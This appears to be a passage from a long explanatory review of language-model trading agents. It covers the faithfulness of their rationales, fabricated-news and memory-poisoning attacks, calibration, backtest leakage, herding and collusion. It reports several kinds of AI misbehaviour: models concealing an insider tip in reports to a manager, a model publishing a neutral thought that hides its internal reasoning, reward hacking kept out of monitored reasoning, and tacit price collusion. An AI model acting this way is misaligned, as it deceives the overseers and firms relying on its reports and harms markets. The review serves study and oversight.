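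Both models leaned more towards concealment when the manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This is evidence of more than random error, since their answers depended on whether they could mislead the manager. But the size of the effect varied greatly with the wording, and for Gemma it was 59 points when the question was framed positively and 8 when it was framed negatively. Spelling out the tactic of crediting public analysis, rather than supplying only a motive, raised concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The models evidently did not work out the whole tactic from the motive alone.

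A false report misleads a manager whether or not the model intended anything. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If much of the behavior comes from the role and objective in the prompt, a firm can reduce it by changing them, though the 80% figure for teams with ethical instructions shows that this can fall far short.

Shkolnikov also tested how models explain themselves after the fact. He told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked afterwards which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten, although every run had been identical up to that question. The models had not made a choice until they were asked about it. When an option was already written into the conversation, they recalled it almost every time, and they could then give reasons for it that had played no part in its selection.

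If a compliance officer asks an agent on Friday why it made a purchase on Monday, the agent reads the record of the trade and generates a plausible explanation, much as an outsider would. A rationale the agent wrote before the order is better evidence, because it could at least have influenced the order.

### Justifications for real trades

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, a contest with real money in October and November 2025. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures without human intervention. They saw prices and other market figures but no news. Each model returned its decisions every two or three minutes. For every new position, it gave a short justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a plan for closing the position.

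One of Claude's trades shows how much such a justification can leave out. On 19 October, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 and wrote that the price was breaking upwards with strong momentum. It cited three technical indicators, and all three figures match the data it had received. It also described the price as "well above" its recent average, although the gap was 0.2%. More importantly, it mentioned neither the size of the purchase nor the leverage. The purchase was worth about $67,000 in an account of just over $10,000, with leverage of 20, meaning that Claude put up only a twentieth of the amount. In its longer reasoning, Claude proposed both the size and the leverage but hardly argued for them. The justification included a stop-loss at $106,361, but not the fact that a fall to that price would have cost about $1,030, or a tenth of the account. Bitcoin reached Claude's target the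 next day, and the trade earned about $1,800 before fees.

Nof1 found a clearer mismatch while developing the contest. In one version, a model could choose to do nothing at most three times in a row and had to publish a one-line thought with each action. Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold its position a fourth time. The model then submitted a change to its trading plan, published a neutral thought justifying it, and went back to holding. Anyone reading only the published line would have seen a routine revision. This was a single model in a test version, not one of the contestants, so the case shows that published and internal reasoning can differ, but not how often they do.

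Internal reasoning may also be incomplete, so researchers compare explanations with how a model's output changes when its inputs change. A standard tool for this is SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model puts the chance of Halden's shares rising at 50% given neither the news nor the price trend, 70% given only the news, 55% given only the trend, and 80% given both. Adding the news raises the estimate by 20 points if it comes before the trend and by 25 if it comes after, so the news gets the average, 22.5 points. The same calculation gives the trend 7.5 points, and the two shares add up to the full 30-point rise. An explanation that the model relied mainly on the trend would therefore be unfaithful.

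AlMarri and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on financial classification tasks, where a model sorts cases using a table of figures. According to Ren and colleagues, the models' accounts of which inputs mattered did not match what drove their answers. SHAP is an approximation, and sorting rows of a table is simpler than trading. But answers based on a few labelled inputs should be among the easiest for a model to explain correctly.

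### How training can hide reasons

Developers improve a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model to produce more of what scores well. If the score depends only on the result, the reasoning can take any form that leads to good results. If the score also depends on the reasoning, the model learns to write reasoning that scores well, which may have little to do with how it reaches its answer.

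In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They then penalized it for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but kept cheating. They therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

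A well-meaning trading firm could teach its agents the same habit. Suppose it penalizes them whenever a rationale mentions chasing a rising price. The agents may stop chasing prices, or they may keep chasing them and cite contracts instead. The rationales would look better either way, so the firm could not tell from them which had happened.

Training already shapes the explanations that some trading models give. Trading-R1 learns to write structured investment arguments and turn them into trades. Ren and colleagues point out that the reward shapes the reasoning in such models, so the text is not a record of how the model made its decision. Another system, SEP, learns from the best of its own explanations, but nothing in the training tests whether they match what it decided. Readers may well find the resulting rationales more convincing, but that is not evidence that they are more faithful.

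### How a false headline turns into orders

Ren and colleagues trace an invented headline through an agent with a memory, and the story of Halden's false contract could take the same path. On Monday, the news analyst includes the story in its report, and the team stores a short conclusion that Halden's outlook is positive. On Wednesday, the trader reads this conclusion and buys 1,200 shares. On Friday, it reads the conclusion again and buys 600 more. By then the agents may no longer see the headline, so the trader cites the positive outlook as its reason for Friday's purchase. A reviewer would see that the team had held this view all week but would find no source for it.

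Such a belief could spread further in FinCon, the team whose manager agent weighs the analysts' findings. The system compares more and less profitable periods, draws lessons from them and passes these to the agents that need them. A lesson based on a false story could therefore reach an agent that never saw the story.

Several experiments have measured how readily models act on false information. In one that Ren and colleagues describe, 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 shares, and the fabricated stories succeeded 62% of the time on average. They worked because they had the same marks of credibility as real news, so a filter that looks only at the text cannot tell them apart. The paper recommends verifying where a story came from and adding extra checks on large positions.

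The rationale can make a false story more persuasive. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a model estimated a 15% chance that Tether, the company behind a widely used digital dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. After reading five fabricated articles about missing reserves, it estimated 95%, and in its reasoning it described the articles as "recent confirmed developments". Tether did not become insolvent. The rationale was probably quite faithful, since the articles did change the forecast, so it would have passed a test of faithfulness alone even though the articles were false.

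Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) estimated the financial cost of such errors in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*. They simulated 14 months of trading on real market data, using a system that combined a statistical price forecast with a language model's reading of the news. On a single day, they altered headlines in ways that a human reader would not notice. Some alterations stopped the model from connecting a headline to the right company, and others reversed the headline's tone. The annual return fell by 17.70 percentage points in the worst case and, according to Ren and colleagues, by 3.67 points on average. The system stayed profitable, so its owner would probably not have noticed anything wrong. The system was not a team of agents, and nobody has shown whether a debate among agents would have caught the altered headlines.

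Models can also defer to an opinion supplied with the facts. Hu and Zhao (2026) built Fin-Bias to test how human judgments in a financial report affect a model's decision. According to a summary by Ren and colleagues, the models largely copied whatever analyst rating the report contained, even a fake one. If a model copies a "buy" rating and then cites profit margins to justify the trade, what it writes about the margins may all be true even though the trade was based on the rating.

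An agent's record of its own position can also be wrong. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) corrupted one part of a trading agent at a time and ran a one-month backtest on a technology-heavy set of about 100 large-company shares. The backtest started with $5,000 and ignored trading costs. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with fake news. It held up to 77% of its portfolio in a single share with fake news and up to 80% with genuine news, so the concentration came from having news, whether genuine or fake.

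An agent that followed fixed steps earned 5.8% when given fake news and never held more than 19% in one stock. Yan and colleagues attribute this steadiness to the agent's structure rather than to any ability to spot false stories. The agent also invested only about a quarter of its money on average. Their main results give no figure for the same agent with genuine news, so they cannot show how the fake news affected its return.

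Corrupting the agent's view of its own account did far more damage. Ren and colleagues report that in one test the portfolio lost 61%, which would have left less than $2,000 of the original $5,000. The agent's overall risk control failed to prevent the loss. In other tests, almost the entire portfolio ended up in a single stock. False entries in the agent's memory persisted from one session to the next.

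Each step towards such a loss can look reasonable. Suppose the Halden team owns 1,200 shares in a company that its trader agent rates as attractive, but the team's records show none. The agent buys another 1,200, and does so again the next day if the error persists. Each rationale would make sense for a first purchase, and a reviewer could find the mistake only by comparing the agent's records with the broker's.

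Losses are also an unreliable sign of such errors. Ren and colleagues report that in Na and colleagues' (2026) experiment on trading teams, the median loss from a successful attack was zero. A false fact sometimes leads to a profitable trade, and then nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

### Whether the confidence is justified

A forecaster is well calibrated if events that it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Nel's KalshiBench (2025) tested models' calibration with questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The questions resolved after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Ren and colleagues report that every model was overconfident and that additional reasoning made calibration worse. Only one model did better than a forecaster who knew only how often such events happen (the base rate).

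Overconfidence is especially costly when confidence determines the size of a trade. The Kelly rule, a standard formula for sizing bets, recommends staking a fraction 2p − 1 of one's money on an even-money bet with a probability p of winning. An agent that rates its chances at 90% would stake 80% of its money. If its true chance is 60%, it should stake only 20%. The long-run growth rate per bet is

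p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

where f is the fraction staked. With p at 60%, staking 20% each time makes the money grow by about 2% per bet. Staking 80% makes it shrink by about 25% per bet, although the agent wins more often than it loses.

Shares are not even-money bets, and few investors would stake so much, but some systems do use stated confidence in this way. Nof1's instructions tied position size partly to the model's confidence score, and AgenticAITA blocked proposals with a score below 0.60. Ren and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether poor calibration loses money by making positions the wrong size.

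Alpha Arena does not settle the matter. While the contest was still running, Nof1 observed that Qwen3-Max usually reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and that confidence seemed unrelated to performance. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that four of the six models finished with losses. OpenAI's model, the least confident, lost the most, 63%, while Qwen, the most confident, was one of the two that avoided a loss. With six models and just over two weeks of trading, this could easily be luck.

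A model may do better if it can decline to answer. In another test that Ren and colleagues describe, a system called FinAbstain could withhold a forecast when there was little evidence, and this raised the accuracy of the forecasts it did make. A trading agent can likewise choose not to trade a share.

### Reasoning and memory in backtests

Good results in a backtest are weak evidence of sound reasoning if the model remembers the period from its training. Sarkar and Vafa (2025) found that a model identified COVID-19 as a risk when reading company earnings calls from 2019. Telling it to ignore later events did not help. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that models could recall exact index levels and returns from before their training cutoffs, and could infer a company's hidden name and the date from small clues. Ren and colleagues cite both papers.

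A model that recalls a rally can easily find reasons for it, because documents from that time will usually contain some. The rationale then looks like a forecast, and every fact in it may be correct and have been available on the day of the trade.

One way to test whether agents are remembering past markets is to run the same agents on data from after the training cutoff. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Profit Mirage*, and the agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62%, according to Ren and colleagues. The return of one well-known agent, FinMem, fell by about 72%. We would expect such falls if the agents had partly been remembering, though differences between market periods may also explain some of the decline.

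Other studies find that memory plays a smaller part. ChronoGPT-Instruct is a set of models, each trained only on text published by a given year. A strategy that used them had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for strategies that used two models without that restriction. Ren and colleagues conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent ability to predict was genuine. In an earlier experiment by Glasserman and Lin (2023), removing company names from headlines improved GPT-3.5's returns, because general knowledge about a company distracted the model more than knowledge of the future helped it.

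A backtest can also leak future information through the dates attached to news. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) scored the tone of recent headlines about each share and found no relation to the next week's returns. When it matched the same headlines to returns by calendar day instead of publication time, it found a small but statistically significant correlation of 0.032. The correlation appeared because companies often publish results after trading ends. Of the headlines that reported new facts about earnings, 39% came out after the close. A backtest that files these under the same day lets the agent buy at a closing price set before the news was published. The agent's stated reason for the trade would then cite a real headline that nobody could have read before the close.

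Longer tests remove much of the apparent skill. FINSABER, by Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), covered 20 years and more than 100 shares, whereas earlier studies typically used three to eight shares over a few months. It also avoided survivorship bias, the error of testing only companies that still exist. Ren and colleagues report that the advantages claimed for language-model strategies largely disappeared. The strategies took too little risk when markets rose and too much when markets fell. Most of those 20 years must have preceded the models' training cutoffs, so the models' memory of that period should have helped. The strategies still lost their advantage, which suggests that the earlier results also depended on a favorable choice of shares and dates.

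### What a reviewer can still learn from a rationale

People who defend written reasoning can accept most of this evidence. They argue that a rationale can be useful even if it doesn't fully explain a decision, as long as it sometimes reveals a problem that nothing else would.

Nof1's experience suggests that a model's written reasoning can reveal errors that its orders don't. Early versions of Nof1's prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order despite a note explaining the arrangement. Reversing the list fixed the error. A smaller Qwen model bought at 4,463.7 and set a target it described as 0.5% higher, but wrote 4,477 instead of about 4,486. Its reasoning shows that it noticed the inconsistency, hesitated and failed to take its profit. An order history would have shown only that the model kept its position. In the insider-tip experiments,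 private reasoning also exposed the false report.

But an admission of wrongdoing in a rationale is stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of an agent's trades are improper, that the agent admits this in its reasoning in 60% of those cases, and that 1% of proper trades contain something that looks like an admission. If a reviewer finds an apparent admission, the chance that the trade was improper rises from 5% to 76%. If the reviewer finds none, the chance falls only to about 2%. Now suppose that training has taught the agent to admit only 10% of its improper trades. An admission still deserves attention, but a clean rationale barely lowers the chance, from 5% to 4.6%. The real rate of admission is unknown for any trading agent, and Baker and colleagues found that a penalty meant to stop misbehavior can lower it.

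The quality of the argument is also a poor guide. In Huang and colleagues' portfolio debates, runs with higher-scoring reasoning earned no more than the others. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation, ReguSim, in which agents cited the rules and sounded compliant while placing orders that broke them. A reviewer reassured by good prose or a mention of the rules will therefore approve some bad trades.

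A rationale is most useful as a list of claims to check. In Halden's case, the reviewer would go straight to the contract and could expose the false story with one call to the water utility. Even if the contract were real, the reviewer would not know whether it had led to the order. The reviewer could test this by running the decision several times with the story and several times without it. If the team buys 1,200 shares just as often without the story, the contract was not the reason for the order.

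## When agents at different firms trade alike

The false story about Halden's contract could reach many firms at once. If 900 of 1,000 agent-run accounts buy the share on the same morning, the market's records show a wave of buying but not its cause.

The agents may be herding, which strictly means following other traders against one's own information. An agent herds if its own research suggests that Halden is overpriced but it buys because others are buying. The agents may instead have read the same story, or run on similar models that draw the same conclusion from it, without paying attention to one another. People often call this herding too, but a clearer name is correlated trading, which means only that many traders act alike. The agents could also be colluding, which means coordinating so that they all earn more than they would by competing.

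The right remedy depends on why the agents trade alike. Hiding other traders' orders from an agent might stop it from herding, but it would not help if the agents had all read the same false story.

Economists disagree about why people herd. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) contrasts two theories. In one, fund managers copy their peers to protect their careers. In the other, beliefs spread through a market like an infection, whether or not adopting them makes sense for each person. A language model has no career to protect, though a firm could create a similar incentive by ranking its agents against their rivals.

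### When the shared judgement is right

Correlated trading is often useful. Suppose Halden's shares trade at $40 because investors believe it has a contract, and would be worth $30 without it. If a thousand agents discover on the same morning that the contract doesn't exist, their selling quickly pushes the price towards $30, so people who buy that afternoon don't overpay. If the agents had disagreed, the price would have stayed too high for longer.

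Ross and colleagues, a group from MIT and Harvard, separate this kind of agreement from the harmful kind by splitting each trade into two parts:

trade = λ × gap + residual

The gap is the share's true value minus its price, and λ measures how strongly the agent trades to close it. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, an agent with a λ of 1.25 would buy 25 shares because of the gap. If it buys 33, the other eight are the residual, which the agent may have bought in response to a rising price or an enthusiastic comment. Like errors within a team, agents' residuals largely cancel out only if they are independent, whereas correlated residuals push the price in the same direction.

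To measure this correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 invented market situations, which varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five answers per situation, estimated each model's response to the gap, and treated the rest as the residual. They then compared the residuals for all 21 pairs of models.

Two models' residuals moved together more closely when the models scored higher on general tests of ability. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. The shared part accounted for about half of a typical model's residual variance, so even a very large group of such models would be equivalent to only about two independent agents.

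Ross and colleagues' data are too thin to support their conclusion that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of the correlation. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them form only three same-company pairs. Kim and colleagues' much larger comparison did find a company effect. The link between correlation and ability could also arise because weaker models answer more erratically, which would lower their correlations even if their habits were equally similar. Because all the models saw the same trends and analysts' views, part of the shared residual may be a sensible response to that information.

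The researchers then simulated a market in a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and dropped to $90 in round 66. Copies of one language model traded alongside noise traders, which buy and sell at random. Each copy received recent prices, its own holdings and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the net buying per trader.

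With each of the three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the noise traders. When only language models traded, the remaining pricing error averaged $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The error was smaller for models that ordered more shares per dollar of mispricing, which ranged from about 1.5 shares for Gemini to 1.15 for Sonnet.

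### The same traders with a misleading story

In another experiment, Ross and colleagues added eight comments to the text every agent read each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the language models still priced the share better than noise traders did. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. In markets made up only of language models, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders.

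After the jump to $120, the agents should have bought, because the price was still near $100. But the misleading comments said that estimates were 25% to 30% too high. That would make the share worth only $92 to $96, so an agent that believed them would sell. With generic comments, every order pushed the price towards the true value. With the misleading ones, only 68% of Gemini's orders did, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Adding agents made the error larger, because each new one made the same mistake.

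A mixture of models would have offered only partial protection. Ross and colleagues divide the residual into a part that agents from one model family share, a part that all agents share because they face the same situation, and a part unique to each agent. Suppose these make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.2. Mixing families removes the first part but not the second, which grows when every agent reads the same false story.

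The experiment was a harsh test in a simple market with one share, and it ran only three times per condition, compared with five in the earlier experiment. In the worst case, only the agents that had just read the comments had reason to doubt them. Since the comments also told the agents what to do, the agents may have been obeying them as much as believing them. Each market also contained copies of only one model, which would have been alike at any level of ability. Ross and colleagues therefore have evidence that better models are more alike and that a shared falsehood ruins prices, but no experiment that connects the two.

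### Models that ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They tested language models for herding in the strict sense, using an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run in 2009 with 32 finance professionals in London.

In the experiment, an asset will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0, and its price starts at 50. Each trader sees all the earlier trades and receives a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. The trader must say what it would do with each signal. If it would buy on either colour after a run of purchases, it is herding, because its own signal no longer affects its decision.

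The experiment had two main versions. In one, the price already reflects all the information in earlier trades, so it always pays to follow one's own signal. In the other, the dealer who sets the price does not know whether there has been any news and adjusts the price slowly. Earlier trades then contain information that the price does not yet reflect, so it sometimes pays to follow the crowd. The model figures below are averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

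| Decision | People, price keeps up | Models, price keeps up | People, price lags | Models, price lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Followed one colour, did not trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Followed the crowd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Other | 20.9% | 0.1% | 20.4% | 0% |

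The models never herded in either version. Hansen and Lee had to use simulation to estimate how often the people followed or opposed the crowd, but the overall difference between the people and the models is clear. They suggest that markets with more AI-guided trading could have fewer price bubbles.

However, the models acted independently partly because they failed to use the evidence. In one session where the price lagged, earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and stayed out once, and the price was 62. For a trader who knows there has been news, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.3, and each sale divides them by the same number. Three more purchases than sales make the odds about 11.5 to 1. Even after a blue signal, the chance that the asset is worth 100 is 83%, so buying at 62 was right whichever colour the trader saw. Claude 3.7 ignored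 the earlier trades, valued the asset at 30 after a blue signal, and chose to sell.

Following the crowd would have been profitable in 37% of the models' decisions in this version. When Hansen and Lee told the models when it was profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency. A trading firm would have good reason to give its agents similar advice, although the right moment is rarely so obvious in real markets. The four models in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may also work out what other people's trades imply without being told.

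Reversing the colours also caused errors. In the version where the price lagged, the models followed their signals 98.5% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 51% of the time when the colours were reversed. In a quarter of decisions with reversed colours, they bought on bad news or sold on good. Claude 3.5 made all of these errors and got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected. If many firms had relied on Claude 3.5, their agents would all have made the same mistake without copying one another.

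### How both results can hold

Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own independently drawn signal, so agents that relied on their signals often traded differently. In the study by Ross and colleagues, all the agents received the same comments, and those that relied on them traded alike. A model that relies on the information in its prompt will therefore act independently in the first setting and trade like the other agents in the second.

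Agents at competing firms are probably closer to the second case, because they read much of the same news. Hansen and Lee accept that AI could make the signals themselves more alike if traders also use it to interpret the news, which in the experiment would mean deciding whether a signal is white or blue.

Ignoring the crowd could also make a false story harder to correct. If a few investors phone the water utility, learn that Halden has no contract and start selling, their sales are a warning to everyone else. An agent that gives other people's trades no weight will miss that warning.

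*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models kept prices close to the true value in a type of market where people often produce bubbles and crashes. But the models' final portfolios were closer in value to one another than people's were, which suggests that the models traded in less varied ways.

### Simulated crowds

In other simulations, agents influence one another directly. *TwinMarket* (2025) describes a simulated stock market with a news system and a social network. Ren and colleagues report that up to 1,000 investor agents traded in it. Optimistic beliefs spread and became self-fulfilling, because agents that expected prices to rise bought shares and pushed prices up. According to *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), rumours and trust in dominant voices could also shift the mood of the whole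 market.

These results don't contradict the Federal Reserve experiments, because TwinMarket was designed to reproduce the behavior of human investors, whose beliefs spread through social networks. The simulation is better evidence that language models can imitate a bubble than that agents trading for profit would cause one.

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents would switch to a trading style because it was popular. Each of four models played some agents with a herding tendency and some without, and the simulation regularly showed the agents how many of them used each style. Qwen was the only model whose agents meant to herd switched to the majority's style on significantly weaker evidence than its other agents did. The p-value was 0.04, but testing four models gives almost a one-in-five chance of at least one significant result even if none of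 them herds.

The instructions mattered more in the simulated market in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), which had dividends and a running list of buy and sell orders. Short instructions made each agent a type of trader, such as a value investor, who buys shares that look cheap, or a momentum trader, who follows price trends. The agents kept to these roles even when doing so lost money. In one scenario, the price started at $56, although the expected dividend of $1.40 and an interest rate of 5% implied a value of $28. Whether markets like this produced a bubble depended on the mix of agents.

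Agents at different firms may also trade alike if many customers copy the same popular prompt. Their agents may all follow the same strategy, even after it stops working. Lopez-Lira warns that similar underlying models could have the same effect. Xia and colleagues regard simulations of this kind as a way to generate hypotheses, which is a fair view of what these simulated markets can support.

### 200 agents at live prices

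The best evidence from outside a simulated market comes from Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*. They gave each of 200 agents a $100,000 practice account to trade at live American share prices for seven trading days in October 2026. The agents used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each model, one group of ten worked in isolation, while the members of four other groups could read one another's posts or notes. Each agent controlled only its own account, so the agents that could communicate resemble traders at different firms who read the same online forum.

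The researchers measured the overlap between two portfolios by taking the smaller of the two percentage holdings in each stock and adding these up. If one account has 20% in Halden and 10% in Nvidia, and another has 12% and 25%, the overlap is 12% plus 10%, or 22%. They left out a fund that tracks the whole market, which the instructions had offered as a neutral choice.

Communication was clearly associated with more overlap for two of the four models. In the DeepSeek groups, the average overlap was 14% for isolated agents and 30% to 40% for those that could communicate. For Grok, it was 8% in isolation and 20% to 44% in the three groups with a message board. A fourth Grok group, whose agents could read one another's notes but not post messages, averaged only 11%. At least five of these agents wrote that their colleagues' shares were crowded or that they would not copy them.

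Isolated agents still traded alike. All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day, and five isolated ones bought at the same price in the same second. Those five were not herding, because they could not see what the others were doing. Fayaz and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure herding as the similarity beyond what isolated agents show.

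Selling stood out by that standard. In the isolated groups, between 14% and 53% of sales came within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same share. In the 16 communicating groups, between 40% and 91% did, and each group's percentage was higher than that of the isolated group with the same model.

The agents did not seem to copy one another's trades immediately. Each morning, the software started them in an order unrelated to their earlier behaviour, so some could see a colleague's new post and others could not. Seeing a post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse its wording. The estimated effect on that morning's trades was 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 9.3, so there may have been a modest effect or none.

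Trading rules spread more slowly, over one to four trading days. In one Opus group, all ten members moved their stop-losses on TSMC to between $438 and $442 over two afternoons, eight of them to exactly $440. The agents may have found a colleague's reasoning convincing, in which case this was not herding in the strict sense.

Agents that held the same shares also lost money together. The 200 accounts lost about $112,000 on semiconductor shares, and every member of the two worst groups lost money on them. But the experiment covered one week and had only one group for each combination of model and type of communication, so chance events within a group could explain some of the differences. Whichever of the four models they used, agents delegated research to the same few other models, which may have made them more alike. Practice orders do not move prices, so the experiment could not show how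 synchronised selling would have affected the market.

### Collusion without an agreement

Traders can collude without agreeing to. Dou, Goldstein and Ji showed this using simulated markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their traders were programs that learn by trial and error, not language models. The programs learned to compete less aggressively and so earned higher profits, without communicating. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports newer research by Dou and Goldstein, in which informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. For example, the AI traders might buy together to push a price up, then sell to the investors who follow.

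*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested whether written reasoning makes language models easier to police, using nine models in a pricing game from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two or three copies of a model played competing firms, each setting a price in each of 300 rounds. With two firms and a production cost of 1, competition should lead to a price of about 1.47, while firms that maximized their joint profit would charge about 1.92. Lee and Park scored profits from 0 for the competitive level to 1 for the joint maximum. With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. With three firms, the scores fell to 0.36 and 0.27.

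The researchers then compared the factors each model said influenced its prices, such as a rival's last price, with the factors statistically linked to those prices. GPT-5's explanation matched its behavior best of all nine models, although it kept prices above the competitive level. Sonnet, the most collusive model, had one of the worst matches. Across the models, the accuracy of these explanations had no reliable relationship with collusion, so an inspector who looked only for false explanations could have passed GPT-5.

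Lee and Park go further in their subtitle, claiming that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect collusion". Their results are more mixed. The Claude models stated their cooperative intent openly, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have identified it from the reasoning alone. The results better support their advice to check the prices as well as the reasoning.

The game involved shops setting prices, and trading agents may behave differently. Ren and colleagues describe a closer case, a simulated continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers post offers as on a stock exchange. Sellers colluded much more when they could message one another.

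### Measuring herding in live trading

The standard measure comes from a 1992 study of institutional investors by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny. For each share and period, it is

H = |p − p̄| − A

where p is the proportion of active traders in that share who are buying, p̄ is the average of this proportion over all shares, and A is the difference that chance alone would produce. Suppose ten agent accounts trade Halden one day and eight of them buy, while the average across all shares is half. The difference is 0.30. Ten accounts deciding independently would differ from one half by 0.12 on average, so H is 0.18. If 80 out of 100 accounts buy, chance explains only 0.04 and H rises to 0.26.

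To calculate H, a researcher needs each account's purchases and sales, a reliable label for the accounts that agents control, and enough agent accounts trading the same share in the same period. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied the measure, or a correlation of positions, to live trading by agents. They suggest starting with public contests such as Alpha Arena, where outsiders can verify the trades. But Alpha Arena had only six accounts, so chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.16. Robinhood is better placed to calculate H because it has far more agent accounts.

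Even with good data, H would miss some correlated trading because it subtracts the general tendency to buy, which the three models in Zhang's study shared. If every agent buys nearly every share it trades, H stays close to zero even though the agents all act alike.

A high H would not prove herding either, because agents that read the same story produce the same pattern as agents that copy one another. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need to know what each agent had read before it placed its order, including any trades by others. Fayaz and colleagues could record this because they ran all 200 agents themselves. A broker sees the orders, but when customers connect their own agents, much of what those agents read may exist only in the customers' systems.

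## How automated selling can deepen a market fall

Correlated trading is most dangerous in a falling market, because each agent's sale can set off another's. Suppose many of Halden's shareholders use agents with an automatic risk rule, such as a stop-loss. A false story lowers the price and triggers some of the rules. The resulting sales lower the price further and trigger more rules, including those of investors who never saw the story. This is one form of synchronised selling, in which similar rules cause many automated portfolios to cut their holdings at once.

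### How a fall feeds on itself

Let κ be the further fall that each unit of fall causes through automatic sales. If the price first drops by 2% and κ is 0.5, the first round of sales takes off another 1%, the second 0.5%, the third 0.25%, and so on. The total is

first move × (1 + κ + κ² + …) = first move / (1 − κ)

The 2% fall becomes 4% when κ is 0.5, 10% when it is 0.8 and 40% when it is 0.95. If κ is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the fall continues until new buyers arrive, the sellers run out of shares or the exchange stops trading.

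Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives κ as the product of the agents' share of the market, the fraction of their money that follows the rule, the amount this money sells per unit of fall, and the effect of the sales on the price. In an invented example, agents hold 10% of the market, half of their money follows the rule, and a 1% fall makes that half sell 2% of its value. They therefore sell 0.1% of the market. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%, these sales lower them by 0.5%, so κ is 0.5. With a market share of 5%, the agents would turn a 2% fall into a 2.7% fall. With 15% they would turn it into an 8% fall, and at 20% κ would reach 1. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) derives a similar threshold for portfolios that learn from returns affected by their own trades.

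In a real market, κ changes as the price falls. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) models a cascade of stop-losses. In such a cascade, κ depends on how many stop-losses lie just below the current price. If Halden trades at $40 and most of its shareholders have set their stop-losses at $37, a fall to $38 may fade, while a fall to $37 starts a cascade. Price impact changes too. Under the square-root formula for large orders, each additional share sold moves the price less than the last, which lowers κ as sales build up. But impact also rises with volatility, which raises κ again during a panic.

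### The crashes of 1987, 2007 and 2010

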